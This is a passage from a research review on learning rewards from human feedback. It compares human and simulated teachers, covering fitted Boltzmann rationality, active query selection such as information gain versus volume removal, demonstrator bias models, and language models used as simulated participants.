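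After rating how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge, participants gave three types of feedback. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a proposed route to correct it, and placed obstacles that stopped Elfie and made her replan, which was a variation on switching a robot off. The researchers scored all three by how much closer the resulting routes were to good routes for slippery ground than to good routes for stable ground.

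The table shows how reading that the ground was slippery, instead of stable, changed people's beliefs and feedback. All figures are in standard deviations.

| | Grass setting | Ice setting |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in perceived risk of slipping | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Shift in feedback for each standard deviation of perceived risk | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Shift in feedback explained by perceived risk (95% interval) | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.92) | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) |
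| Remaining shift in feedback | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The description of the ground shifted feedback by about one standard deviation (the sum of the last two rows) in both groups, which is a large effect. The shift didn't differ significantly between choices, corrections and obstacles, so asking for a different type of feedback probably wouldn't solve the problem.

The game's rewards show how far this could mislead a learner. Elfie loses 1 point for each step and 100 for falling into a hole. On slippery ground, Elfie has a one-in-three chance of slipping into a hole from a tile beside it, so stepping there loses about 33 points on average. Someone who believes the ground is slippery should accept a long detour to avoid such a tile. If the ground is actually stable, a learner that assumes everyone knows this will see people go out of their way to avoid harmless tiles, and may conclude that they dislike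 edges or prefer longer routes.

The experiment shows that the descriptions changed people's feedback, but is less conclusive about why. Shaheen and colleagues could randomize what people read but not what they believed, so the link from perceived risk to feedback is a correlation. Roughly half of the effect didn't pass through perceived risk. Some participants may have taken the warning about edges as a hint about which route to pick, although the researchers worded it as a fact about the ground to discourage this. The two descriptions were also far blunter than most real misunderstandings. The researchers didn't train a learner on the feedback, so they didn't measure how wrong the inferred reward would have been.

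### Wrong answers or different goals?

Elfie's helpers all had the same goal, so the researchers could attribute the differences in the helpers' feedback to what each had read. Most studies of preferences can't do this, because they score every agent on the task's built-in reward, which also determines the scripted teacher's answers. A person can disagree with that reward, so a lower score with human labels may mean that people made mistakes or that they wanted something slightly different.

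According to Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on scripted labels can do badly because the reward model doesn't fit the labels or because the agent fails to maximize the learned reward. With human labels, it can also do badly because of labelling errors or because the person's goal differs from the game's. Both of these seem to have played a part in Montezuma's Revenge. The game is very sensitive to wrong labels, but the annotators also penalized the agent for dying, which the game's score doesn't do. That penalty is better described as a difference in goals than as a labelling error.

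The same doubt applies to the largest loss in Metcalf and colleagues' study. If people have a clear idea of what good standing looks like, and it differs from the built-in reward, an agent trained on their labels could score 0.61 without anyone having made an error. People judging the finished agents might even rate the scripted teacher's agent lower. The high agreement among people on this task fits that explanation, but it would also fit a visual illusion that most people share. Scores on the built-in reward can't distinguish between the two.

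The built-in reward can also miss failures. Metcalf and colleagues noticed that the agent people had taught to "walk" was really running, since one frame shows it with both feet off the ground. Human labels scored 0.80 on this task, which may overstate how well the agent learned to walk.

A high score does not always mean that people agreed with the built-in reward. On Enduro, people rewarded progress that earned nothing in the game, and the agent got a better game score because of it. The loss in score therefore does not measure how often people answered wrongly, and it could overestimate or underestimate the harm their errors did.

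Some experimenters reduce the disagreement by telling people more about what the reward favours. Kharyal and colleagues told participants that slow, controlled movements were better than fast, unstable ones, and that staying near the target was better than touching it and leaving. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers answered 400 questions about a robot arm opening a window, with each clip's total reward displayed above it. The researchers meant the totals only as a soft reference, but anyone who followed them would have given the same answers as the scripted teacher. This help makes the built-in reward a fairer standard, but makes the study less like ordinary use, where nobody has written a reward function to consult.

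*LEMUR* (2026) instead gives its human teachers conflicting goals. Two of the paper's authors each answered 200 questions about the same simulated cheetah, one preferring fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. One agent learned to take long, bounding strides, while the other moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. If judged by a reward for speed alone, the crouching agent would seem to have learned from bad labels, even though its teacher had asked for that kind of movement.

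## Does choosing the questions or environments still help when people respond?

Whatever is lost overall when people replace a simulator, a method that chooses its own questions is still worth using if it beats random choice. Measuring how that advantage changes takes four scores:

change in advantage = (active − random, with people) − (active − random, with the simulator)

Suppose active questions score 80 and random questions 60 with a simulated teacher, but 55 and 45 with people. Active questions score 25 points lower with people, and their advantage over random questions halves from 20 points to 10, but they are still the better method. The advantage could also grow with people, for instance if random questions confuse them in ways the simulator doesn't model.

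### Fitting β to the person

An active learner chooses a question by predicting the answers, so it needs some idea of how reliable those answers will be. Ghosal and colleagues estimate this from calibration tasks, in which they tell the person what reward to pursue. They then choose the β that makes the person's responses most probable:

β̂ = argmax over β of [β·r(c_h) − log Σ exp(β·r(c))]

Here c_h is the option the person chose, and the sum is over all the options. With several responses, the learner adds up one expression for each. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best β is the one at which a Boltzmann demonstrator's expected reward equals the reward the person obtained.

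Suppose someone answers 20 comparisons in which one path is always worth 1 more than the other. If they pick the better path 15 times, the estimated Boltzmann rationality coefficient is ln(15/5), or 1.1. If they pick it 18 times, the estimate is ln(18/2), or 2.2. If they pick it all 20 times, there is no finite estimate, so a short calibration can't measure how reliable a very good teacher is.

Ghosal and colleagues used 20 calibration responses in their simulations, five for each of four rewards. When the simulated person was very noisy, a learner with the fitted β inferred new rewards much better than one that assumed a β of 1, and about as well as one that knew the true β.

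Overestimating β did far more damage than underestimating it. If a person chooses an option that is d points worse than the best one, the learner gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β̂d) under the true reward, where β̂ is the β it assumes. For a choice 1 point worse than the best, this limit is 37% when β̂ is 1, 0.7% when it is 5, and 0.005% when it is 10. If β̂ is too low, the learner treats good answers as weaker evidence than they are, but more answers can usually make up for this.

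Even if a person never errs, another reward can fit their choices better than the true one, although Ghosal and colleagues argue that in this case the true reward fits as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes. Suppose the detour around the rug is worth 1 more to someone than crossing it. A learner that assumes a β of 1 gives their choice of the detour a probability of 73% under that reward, but 88% under a reward that makes the detour worth 2 more. The learner would then overestimate how much the person minds the rug, although it would still send the robot around it. In the simulations, underestimating β similarly made the inferred weights less accurate but hardly affected regret.

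A fitted β can help even with people who don't follow the Boltzmann model. It reduced regret for simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted or who attended only to the most intense moments, but not for optimistic ones. On a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is a random one, regret for a demonstrator with both of the first two biases averaged 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 when the learner knew the biases exactly.

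The invented maze with the hidden gap shows the limits of a single number. If the calibration used that maze, with half the tasks under each reward, the learner's confidence after one missed gap would fall from 99.3% to about 80%, much closer to the correct 71%. But it would also be only 80% sure after seeing someone go through the gap, when it should be 99% sure.

### When a comparison is worth more than a demonstration

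In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, a choice between two paths revealed more than a demonstration when β was low, even though a demonstrator can choose from every possible path. This was true even when β was the same for both types of feedback.

An invented example shows why. A learner has to infer whether a person likes or dislikes walking on the rug and whether they like or dislike passing the window. A path's value goes up by 1 for each preference it matches and down by 1 for each it goes against. Four paths cover every combination of crossing or avoiding the rug and passing or avoiding the window, and another 20 paths have a value of 0 for everyone. In a comparison, the learner shows the person two paths that differ only in whether they cross the rug.

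| Person's β | Information from one comparison | Information from one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 3 | 0.97 bits | 1.86 bits |

At a β of 0.5, the demonstrator takes one of the 20 worthless paths about 80% of the time, and the learner finds out nothing. A comparison leaves out those paths, so the learner gets some information about the rug even from a hesitant answer. At a β of 3, the demonstrator nearly always takes a revealing path, which gives the learner the answers to both questions.

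Comparisons may also help when someone misunderstands how the environment works. Ghosal and colleagues point out that such a person will plan a poor demonstration but won't necessarily judge two completed paths any worse. A learner that accounted for the misunderstanding could switch to comparisons. This advantage probably depends on people seeing how each path turned out. In Shaheen and colleagues' experiment with the elf, participants saw only planned routes, and what they had read about the ground affected their choices between routes about as much as it affected their other feedback.

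Ghosal and colleagues also tested whether the correct β matters more for choosing the type of feedback or for interpreting it. They gave the learner the correct value for one and a default for the other. In one simulation, the default was 1 and the person was far more reliable at comparisons than at demonstrations. The correct β mattered more for choosing the feedback, because it led the learner to ask for comparisons. Interpreting those comparisons with the default underestimated β, but this did fairly little harm.

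In a second simulation, the default β of 10 was too high for every type of feedback, and demonstrations were the most reliable type. The learner mostly chose demonstrations even with the wrong β, so the correct value mattered more for interpreting feedback than for choosing which type to request. Guessing low when unsure is therefore sound advice for interpreting feedback, but it doesn't help an active learner determine which type to trust more.

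### Seven people on a slippery grid

Ghosal and colleagues then tried calibration with seven people, aged 21 to 58. The participants worked with a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, and the screen showed what each colour was worth. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards.

The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. The game ran at six steps a second, and whenever a participant didn't press a key in time, the marker kept moving in the same direction. For the comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

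For each reward, the learner estimated β from the same person's responses to the other four rewards. It then inferred the reward twice, with the fitted β and with a β of 1. With demonstrations, the fitted β gave significantly better results (p = 0.02). With comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34). The evidence of a benefit was strongest when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001), and Ghosal and colleagues describe that benefit as particularly large.

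This is some of the most direct evidence that an active learner's model of people affects how well its choices work. But the interface created a wide gap in reliability between the two types of feedback, and knowing β should help most when that gap is wide. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they are not all independent. Participants gave all their demonstrations before any comparisons, which suggests that the learner selected from recorded answers rather than deciding what each person should do next.

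The study also had no learner that chose at random. Both versions of the active learner tried to pick the most informative feedback and differed only in β. The result suggests that a bad β can remove much of the benefit of active choice, but it doesn't show whether the learner with the default β would still have beaten random choice, or by how much the fitted one would have.

### Questions that people can answer

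Some comparisons are much harder than others, so the choice of questions matters as well as the type of feedback. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) let the learner construct the two trajectories to be compared. It uses a rule called volume removal, which favors questions whose answers should eliminate the most probability from the candidate rewards. In a driving domain, this learner approached the desired reward faster than methods that asked non-active questions or didn't construct their own. They then ran a user study.

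Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in volume removal. Suppose a robot wants to know how fast to reach for a plate and considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. The rule may lead it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A reliable answer would rule out half the possible speeds, but nobody could tell those two speeds apart.

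The extreme case is a question with two identical trajectories. For a question Q, volume removal maximizes

E[1 − P(q | Q, ω)]

where ω is the reward and q is the person's answer. With two options, this can't exceed one half. Identical trajectories reach that maximum because each answer has a probability of one half under every reward. The rule counts half the probability as removed, although the answer has lowered every candidate reward equally and so taught the learner nothing. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on some other question before it finds this one.

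They propose maximizing the expected information gain instead, which they write as a difference:

information gain = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | ω, Q)]

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's reward. For identical trajectories, both terms are one bit, so the gain is zero. If the first option is obviously better under half the possible rewards and the second is obviously better under the other half, the gain is one bit. The rule therefore selects questions that the robot can't answer but the person can.

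One study compared two rules for choosing questions, one of them based on information gain, in simulation and with people. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person received 15 questions from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each question. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. For the car and the tossing robot, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

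Information gain also did better than volume removal in simulation, so in this case the two active methods ranked the same with simulated and real participants. Only the simulations included random questions. In those simulations, information gain led to significantly fewer wrong answers than volume removal but only slightly fewer than random questions. Evidently, a rule for choosing questions can make them harder to answer than random choice would, and beating such a rule is easier than beating random choice.

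The new rule still relies on the Boltzmann model to predict which questions people will find easy, so it would still favor the maze with the hidden gap. Bıyık and colleagues say the model's accuracy limits their approach. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which reports the same user study, adds that easy questions may make people think the robot hasn't understood something it has already learned.

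Asking about the reward more directly can also help. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) combined comparisons with questions about which features of the robot's behaviour mattered. In simulation, the robot learned faster from this combination than from comparisons alone. In a laboratory study on driving style, people also preferred the robot that had learned from the combination. Here too, the ranking from simulation held with people, but the study compared kinds of question rather than chosen questions with random ones.

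### What is active choice competing with?

The advantage of active learning depends heavily on the baseline. In Palan, Landolfi and colleagues' *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), 15 people trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that learned from a single demonstration followed by 15 actively chosen comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well with either system.

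Participants judged that the robot trained with active questions had done the task better, and they would rather use that system again. In this case the simulation underestimated the advantage, probably because its demonstrations were better than people's. Many participants struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, and the rewards learned from their demonstrations sometimes put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that the robot didn't try to reach the goal when the obstacle was closer.

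Much of this advantage may come from using comparisons, however they are chosen. Fifteen random comparisons after one demonstration might also have beaten five clumsy demonstrations, but no participant received random ones. The robot took about 45 seconds to work out each active question, or 11 minutes for all 15, and several participants complained about the wait. Random questions would have been quicker to produce, so participants could have answered many more of them in the same session. A fair comparison would report the advantage per minute as well as per question.

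Bıyık and colleagues take such costs into account. The designer gives each question a cost, based on how long it takes or how hard it is to interpret, and the learner subtracts this from the information it expects to gain. They prove that the learner should stop asking once no remaining question's expected information exceeds its cost. The costs have to be estimated from real people, because simulated teachers don't experience boredom.

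When a learner doesn't choose its own questions, a person often decides what to teach it. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach the robot Simon to recognize arrangements of paper shapes, such as a "house", which was a pink triangle on top of any square. Only six of the 24 taught the concept exactly when they chose all the examples themselves. Simon learned more accurately, and from fewer examples, when it could ask to see particular ones.

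This study covers concept learning rather than reward learning, but it shows a benefit of active learning that is easy to miss in simulation. Human teachers lose track of what they have already covered, even with only 552 possible arrangements. However, everyone taught without questions first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Each teaching method was also used with a different concept, and some concepts may have been easier than others.

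The questions did not save any time. When Simon asked questions, teachers underestimated what it knew and kept teaching after it had finished learning. They were also free to ignore questions and sometimes did, especially when Simon could already work out the answer. Simulated teachers normally answer every question, so they can't show how much an active learner loses when people stop cooperating.

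The table sets out what each of these studies compared.

| Study | People | Comparison | Result with people | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | 7 | Active choice of feedback with a fitted β or a β of 1 | Fitted β better (p = 0.0001) | Correct β better |
| Bıyık and colleagues | 15 and 12 | Information gain or volume removal | Easier questions (p < 0.005) and preferred behaviour (p < 0.05) | Information gain better |
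| Palan and colleagues | 15 | One demonstration and 15 active questions, or five demonstrations | Active system preferred (p = 0.02) | About equal, by design |
| Cakmak and colleagues | 24 | Robot's questions or teacher's own examples | Robot's questions significantly more accurate | None reported |

None of the four put random questions to people, so they can't supply the human half of the formula for the change in advantage. In other user studies, where people gave robots feedback in comparative language, active questions improved subjective scores over random ones by a modest average of about 8%. Those scores measure people's impressions rather than regret.

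### Has anyone tested environment design with people?

One web search for tests of environment design with human participants found none, though such tests may exist. The top result was the paper by Kleine Buening and colleagues, in which programs gave all the demonstrations.

In 2018, *Active Inverse Reward Design* listed both user studies and the active design of environments as future work. The paper suggested designing environments because a learner can't infer how much a person cares about a feature, such as lava, if the training environment doesn't contain it.

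Cognitive scientists have already run optimized experiments on participants, as Valentin and colleagues did for *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning*. These experiments are meant to reveal how people behave, whereas environment design for reward learning assumes a model of behaviour and is meant to reveal what one person wants. Still, the experiments suggest that giving people algorithmically designed tasks is practical.

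The closest robot study is probably Cakmak and Thomaz's *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (2012), in which 18 people taught the robot Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a drink. Simon then asked two questions about each skill. For the salt, it moved its hand to a new starting position and asked the person to demonstrate from there. This is a small-scale version of environment design, because the learner sets up the situation and the person decides what to do in it. For the cereal, Simon made a movement and asked whether it was right. For the drink, it asked about a feature of the task, such as whether it could pour from different heights.

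| Type of question | Time for the robot to ask | Time for the person to answer | People who ranked it least smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate from a new position | 7 seconds | 24 seconds | 11 of 18 |
| Judge a movement | 14 seconds | 3 seconds | 6 of 18 |
| Answer a question about a feature | 10 seconds | 7 seconds | 1 of 18 |

People took about seven times as long to give a demonstration as to judge a movement. The difference is smaller if Simon's time is included, because Simon had to perform a whole movement before anyone could judge it. A demonstration then takes 31 seconds in total and a judgment 17, so a requested demonstration would need to be nearly twice as informative as a judgment to be worth the time. A simulation that counts only the number of questions does not measure this difference.

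People's low opinion of the demonstration requests may also matter, since Simon's teachers in the earlier study ignored some questions. Each type of question was paired with only one skill, so that low opinion may have had as much to do with the salt skill as with the type of question. But in a separate experiment, where 12 people learned similar tasks from videos and could ask the experimenter anything, only 4% of their questions were requests for another demonstration, while 82% were about features of the task. Merker and colleagues' results also support telling people what the robot is unsure about, since extra demonstrations improved the inferred reward only when the robot named the unclear aim.

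Cakmak and Thomaz wrote Simon's questions in advance and didn't train a learner on the answers, so their study doesn't show whether the requested demonstrations were useful. In one request, Simon held the salt high above the bowl, away from where people had started their own demonstrations. This illustrates a possible benefit and a possible risk of environment design, because a demonstration from there would give a learner information it would otherwise lack, but the person would start from a position they hadn't chosen or practised.

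## Can a more realistic simulator replace participants?

Researchers have tried to avoid the cost of testing on people by building simulators that make more human-like mistakes. To replace participants, a simulator would have to make mistakes in the same places as people and about as often. In the maze with the hidden gap, a program that took a wrong turn 40% of the time, but somewhere people don't, would be little better as a substitute than one that never erred.

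### Biases in the planning equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, start from the equation that a perfect planner uses to value each state:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) · [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The value of state s is the highest return that any action a gives, on average, over the states s′ it might lead to. P is the probability of reaching s′, r is the reward for reaching it, and γ is the discount factor. The planner starts with rough values and reapplies the equation until they converge. Changing one part of the equation produces a planner with a particular bias.

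| Change to the equation | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| Replace the maximum with an average that favors better actions | Boltzmann noise |
| Raise the probabilities to a power n above 1 and rescale them | Illusion of control |
| Multiply each probability by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and rescale | Optimism, or pessimism if ω is negative |
| Replace rewards with their logarithms and give losses a different weight | Loss aversion |
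| Replace the sum of rewards with something closer to their maximum | Attention to the most intense moment |
| Lower γ, or stop after a few steps | Short-sightedness |

For example, suppose an optimist with an ω of 1 faces a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1 less than the alternative. The optimist plans as though the chance were 8%.

Chan and colleagues ran these planners in 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards each. If the learner knew the demonstrator's exact bias, the bias often helped it infer the reward. With enough data, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect planning did.

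In a driving simulation, for example, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever its preferences, so the learner gained only 0.006 of a possible 2 bits of information about them. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, which gave the learner 1 bit.

The learner did much worse when it assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator, sometimes worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial beliefs. This drop in performance was much larger than the differences between one correctly modelled bias and another. In one grid, a short-sighted demonstrator noticed only the nearby reward and walked to it. A learner that assumed Boltzmann behaviour would infer that the distant reward wasn't much better.

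The Boltzmann learner in the random environments always used a β of 10, though. Ghosal and colleagues later found that fitting β recovers much of the loss for some of the same biases, so part of the loss may come from overconfidence. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength also often did better than the Boltzmann learner.

Chan and colleagues used no human data. They point out that an experimenter can't assign biases to people, who "exhibit a mix of them, some yet to be discovered". And if researchers inferred a participant's reward using a mistaken theory of bias, the experiment might never reveal the mistake. Giving participants a stated goal, as the Lunar Lander studies did, reduces this last problem. But researchers still have to find out which biases people have in a given task and how strong they are.

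### Teachers with programmable faults

For comparisons, the best-known set of flawed simulators is B-Pref. Its teacher skips the question if neither clip earns a minimum reward, and calls a tie if the two rewards are nearly equal. Otherwise it samples an answer from the Boltzmann formula, then flips that answer with some fixed probability. The experimenter can also make the teacher forgetful by having the formula give more weight to the end of each clip, so that a reward ten steps before the end counts 35% as much as one at the end.

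Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time to isolate its effect, and they acknowledge that real behaviour may not match any single fault. They did not take any of the settings' values from measurements of people.

On a simulated four-legged robot, agents learned better from an imperfect teacher that called ties or skipped questions than from a perfect one that always picked the clip with the higher reward. Ties may also explain the early advantage of people's labels in Metcalf and colleagues' study, so in this case the simulator was useful for finding what to look for in human data.

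The simulated teacher compares the two clips' rewards directly and calls a tie whenever they are close. A person may miss a real difference between two clips, or may guess when they can't tell them apart. On the four-legged robot, asking about pairs on which the reward model was uncertain worked better than asking about random pairs, even though the teacher called more of the uncertain pairs ties. If people guessed on those pairs instead, the advantage could shrink.

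Later papers have reused B-Pref's settings. *RIME* (2024), which proposes a method for learning from noisy preferences, uses a teacher that calls a tie when two clips' rewards differ by less than 10% of the average reward for a clip of that length. The threshold therefore rises as the robot improves. That seems plausible for people too, but *RIME* took the 10% figure from B-Pref rather than from observing people compare clips.

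Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, extend the approach to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations. Their simulated demonstrations come from trained policies, with random noise added to the recorded states and actions. The noise makes a demonstration less precise, but it wouldn't make a demonstrator overlook a route. Metz and colleagues encourage studies with people to find the right amount of noise for each kind of feedback.

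### A demonstrator who is still learning

All of these simulated people perform as well at the start of a session as at the end. The demonstrator in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* instead starts with no information about the value of any action. It keeps a table of estimated values, uses them in the Boltzmann formula to choose actions, and updates them after each attempt.

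Suppose one button usually gives an apple and another usually gives a banana. The demonstrator's first press is random, so it reveals nothing about which fruit the demonstrator likes. If the demonstrator gets a banana and then tends to press the same button again, it probably likes bananas. This inference holds even if the buttons have no effect on which fruit appears, as long as the demonstrator is still learning what they do. A demonstrator that already knew they had no effect would press at random forever.

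A learner can use this information only if it models the demonstrator as still learning. In a five-by-five grid with 25 possible rewards, the learner initially gave each a probability of 4%. When it wrongly modeled the demonstrator as already knowing the grid, the true reward's probability was barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations. The earliest demonstrations were the most misleading. A rough model of the demonstrator's learning was usually enough to do better. For one demonstrator, a wide range of incorrect settings for that model still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%.

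For this reason, the paper recommends letting people practise before researchers record them. This is harder in environment design, because the learner keeps moving the person to unfamiliar environments and may collect mostly early attempts.

These experiments were entirely simulated, and the demonstrator is a crude model of a person. It learns each reward only by experiencing it, whereas a person can know they hate footprints on the rug without walking across it. It also can't read instructions or generalize from one lava square to another. People probably learn faster than this program, and in a different order.

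### People who repeat their mistakes

A person's errors also tend to be consistent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine someone who can walk to work by route A, B or C. B is the shortest, but the person has taken A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model given the person's destination still predicts B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the others.

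Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies instead of to single paths or actions:

p(π) ∝ exp(β·J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. A policy specifies what a person would do in every state, like a set of habits. Policies with a higher J(π) start out more likely, and each observed action raises the probability of the policies that fit it. If someone has taken route A for four days, the model predicts route A again.

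The possible policies are far too numerous to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a random vector as an extra input. Each vector produces a different policy, and the training favors policies that score well and differ from one another. They then train a second network on thousands of simulated games to predict a player's next action from the earlier ones, and neither network requires human data.

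However, the new model was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a small kitchen. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchen layouts. The new model did almost as well as a behavioural cloning model trained on recordings of human play, although it could learn a player's habits only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

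This is good evidence that consistency is an important part of how people play. It is less clear how much modelling it helps with reward learning, because the model was given the reward in advance. Skalse and Abate showed that a Boltzmann learner can still find the best policies for some people who don't follow the formula. Laidlaw and Dragan's claim that the right reward will be impossible to infer from behaviour alone if the Boltzmann model can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known therefore seems too strong. Milli and Dragan also found that better predictions of behaviour don't guarantee better inferences about the reward.

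The gap maze suggests what the new model might fix. When someone walked past the gap three times, the ordinary learner's odds in favor of reward B rose to 3.3 million to 1. In a simplified version of the new model, the exponential applies to just two policies, always using the gap and never using it, with the same β of 5. The odds then stay at 148 to 1, because the second and third walks only repeat the same policy. The correct odds are about 2.5 to 1, since 40% of people with reward A never see the gap. The new model stops the false confidence from growing, but it still assigns a very low probability to a policy that loses a whole point.

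Laidlaw and Dragan also used their model to train a robot partner for Overcooked. It worked consistently better than a partner trained with the ordinary Boltzmann model, but both played with a program that imitated people. Earlier research had found that scores with this program correlated well with scores with real partners. That makes the program a reasonable stand-in for people in this game, but researchers had to run an experiment with people to find this out.

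### Learning the biases from data

Another option is to have a neural network learn how people plan, so that researchers don't have to specify people's biases in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tries this with a network that takes a map and a reward and outputs the probability of each action. The researchers first train the network on tasks where they know the demonstrator's reward. They then hold the network fixed and search for the reward that makes it reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour on a new task.

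One variant doesn't need known rewards. It first trains a network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together. The first step is essential because a demonstrator who wants to reach the goal and plans well can behave the same way as one who wants to avoid it and plans terribly. Without this step, planning with the learned rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward.

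The table shows how much reward planning with the inferred reward earns, as a percentage of the maximum. The average covers 12 simulated demonstrators, half of them with added Boltzmann noise. An overconfident demonstrator underestimates the chance that a move will go wrong, and a "naive" one gives in to nearby temptations that it didn't foresee.

| Demonstrator | Network assumes perfection | Network assumes Boltzmann | Network learns from known rewards | Network learns without known rewards | Exact planner assumes perfection |
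|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 | 98 |
| Overconfident | 88 | 71 | 82 | 87 | 98 |
| Naive | 86 | 74 | 91 | 88 | 96 |
| Boltzmann | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 9 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7 | 84 | 79 | 86 | 9 |
| Naive, with noise | 53 | 77 | 99 | 76 | 48 |
| Average of all 12 | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 | 72 |

Learning the biases beat either fixed assumption on average. But the network plans imperfectly, and it lost about ten points as a result even when the demonstrator was perfect. For an overconfident demonstrator without noise, an exact planner with the wrong assumption did better than any version of the network, but the same planner failed almost completely on some of the noisy demonstrators. In these grids, allowing for noise often mattered more than identifying the bias.

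The experiment used 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy rather than a single path, and no volunteer could provide that much. One version of the method also needed known rewards for 7,000 of them. Researchers could pool data from many people, but the network would then learn an average planner that may not resemble any of them. The method also assumes that a person plans the same way in similar environments, which the paper calls a strong assumption. All of its demonstrators were programs with biases the researchers had written, so the scores can't show whether the network would pick up a bias nobody had thought of.

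*Modeling human learning of demonstration-based explanations for user-centric explainable AI* (Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2024) does use data from people, but with the roles reversed, so that a person watches a delivery robot and has to work out the robot's reward. The simulated person has an "understanding factor", which sets how much each demonstration changes their beliefs and can rise after feedback.

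The simulation came close to the final test results of the participants shown, but only after the researchers had tuned its settings by hand for each participant. This shows that the simulation is flexible enough to fit these people's results once they are known. To replace participants, it would have to predict the results of people it hadn't been tuned to.

### Language models as participants

Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so they might reproduce human preferences without anyone listing biases. In September 2026, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues tested this in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* with ratings from 321 high school students in Japan. The students answered biology questions, read feedback on their answers, and rated it from 1 to 3 on six criteria such as clarity. The six types of feedback included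 hints, encouragement and a full account of what the answer needed.

For the group comparison, Furuhashi and colleagues averaged the ratings for each of the 36 combinations of feedback type and criterion. The table shows the rank correlation between the models' averages and the students' (1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship) and the average error in points. In the columns marked "with traits", the models received personality profiles sampled from the real students.

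| Model | Correlation | Correlation with traits | Error | Error with traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The errors alone would be misleading, because a preference learner depends on the order of the ratings. Without traits, the smallest model had the lowest error and roughly the right average, but its ratings barely reflected which combinations students rated higher. Even the better correlations may slightly overstate how well the models predict preferences. Some criteria probably get higher ratings than others whatever the feedback, and a model could reproduce that pattern without predicting which feedback students prefer.

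Agreement with individual students was much lower. The correlation was around 0.1 for many models without examples of a student's earlier ratings, and the best result with six examples was 0.48. Part of that improvement could come from learning how generous or strict a student is, which doesn't help predict which of two pieces of feedback the student would choose. Students may also be inconsistent, so even a perfect model of them might have a correlation well below 1.

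The individual figures matter more for reward learning, which usually aims to find out what one person wants. A simulator can match the average student and still be wrong about nearly every individual student.

GPT-5's rating was also at least a full point above the students' average in 65 cases, and never a full point below. Nearly half of those cases involved the feedback that covered everything. A developer who used GPT-5 in place of students would probably end up with feedback that was too long, and adding more simulated students wouldn't correct the bias.

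*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared real and simulated preferences in 78 design tasks and found that the first choices agreed 53% of the time. The average rank agreement was also 0.53, but its standard deviation was 0.46, so a designer could not safely assume that simulated preferences would closely match people's on any particular task. The simulated choices were usually more evenly spread than people's, but in a few tasks people were evenly divided and the models were unanimous, so one adjustment to the models' randomness would not fix both errors.

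*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) comes closest to testing a reward-learning method. The researchers evaluated algorithms that infer a user's preferred writing style, first with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the user and then with people. The results differed greatly. The researchers attribute this partly to the model's biases and partly to human factors, such as people settling for text that was good enough. They also suspect that their experimental setup made the gap larger.

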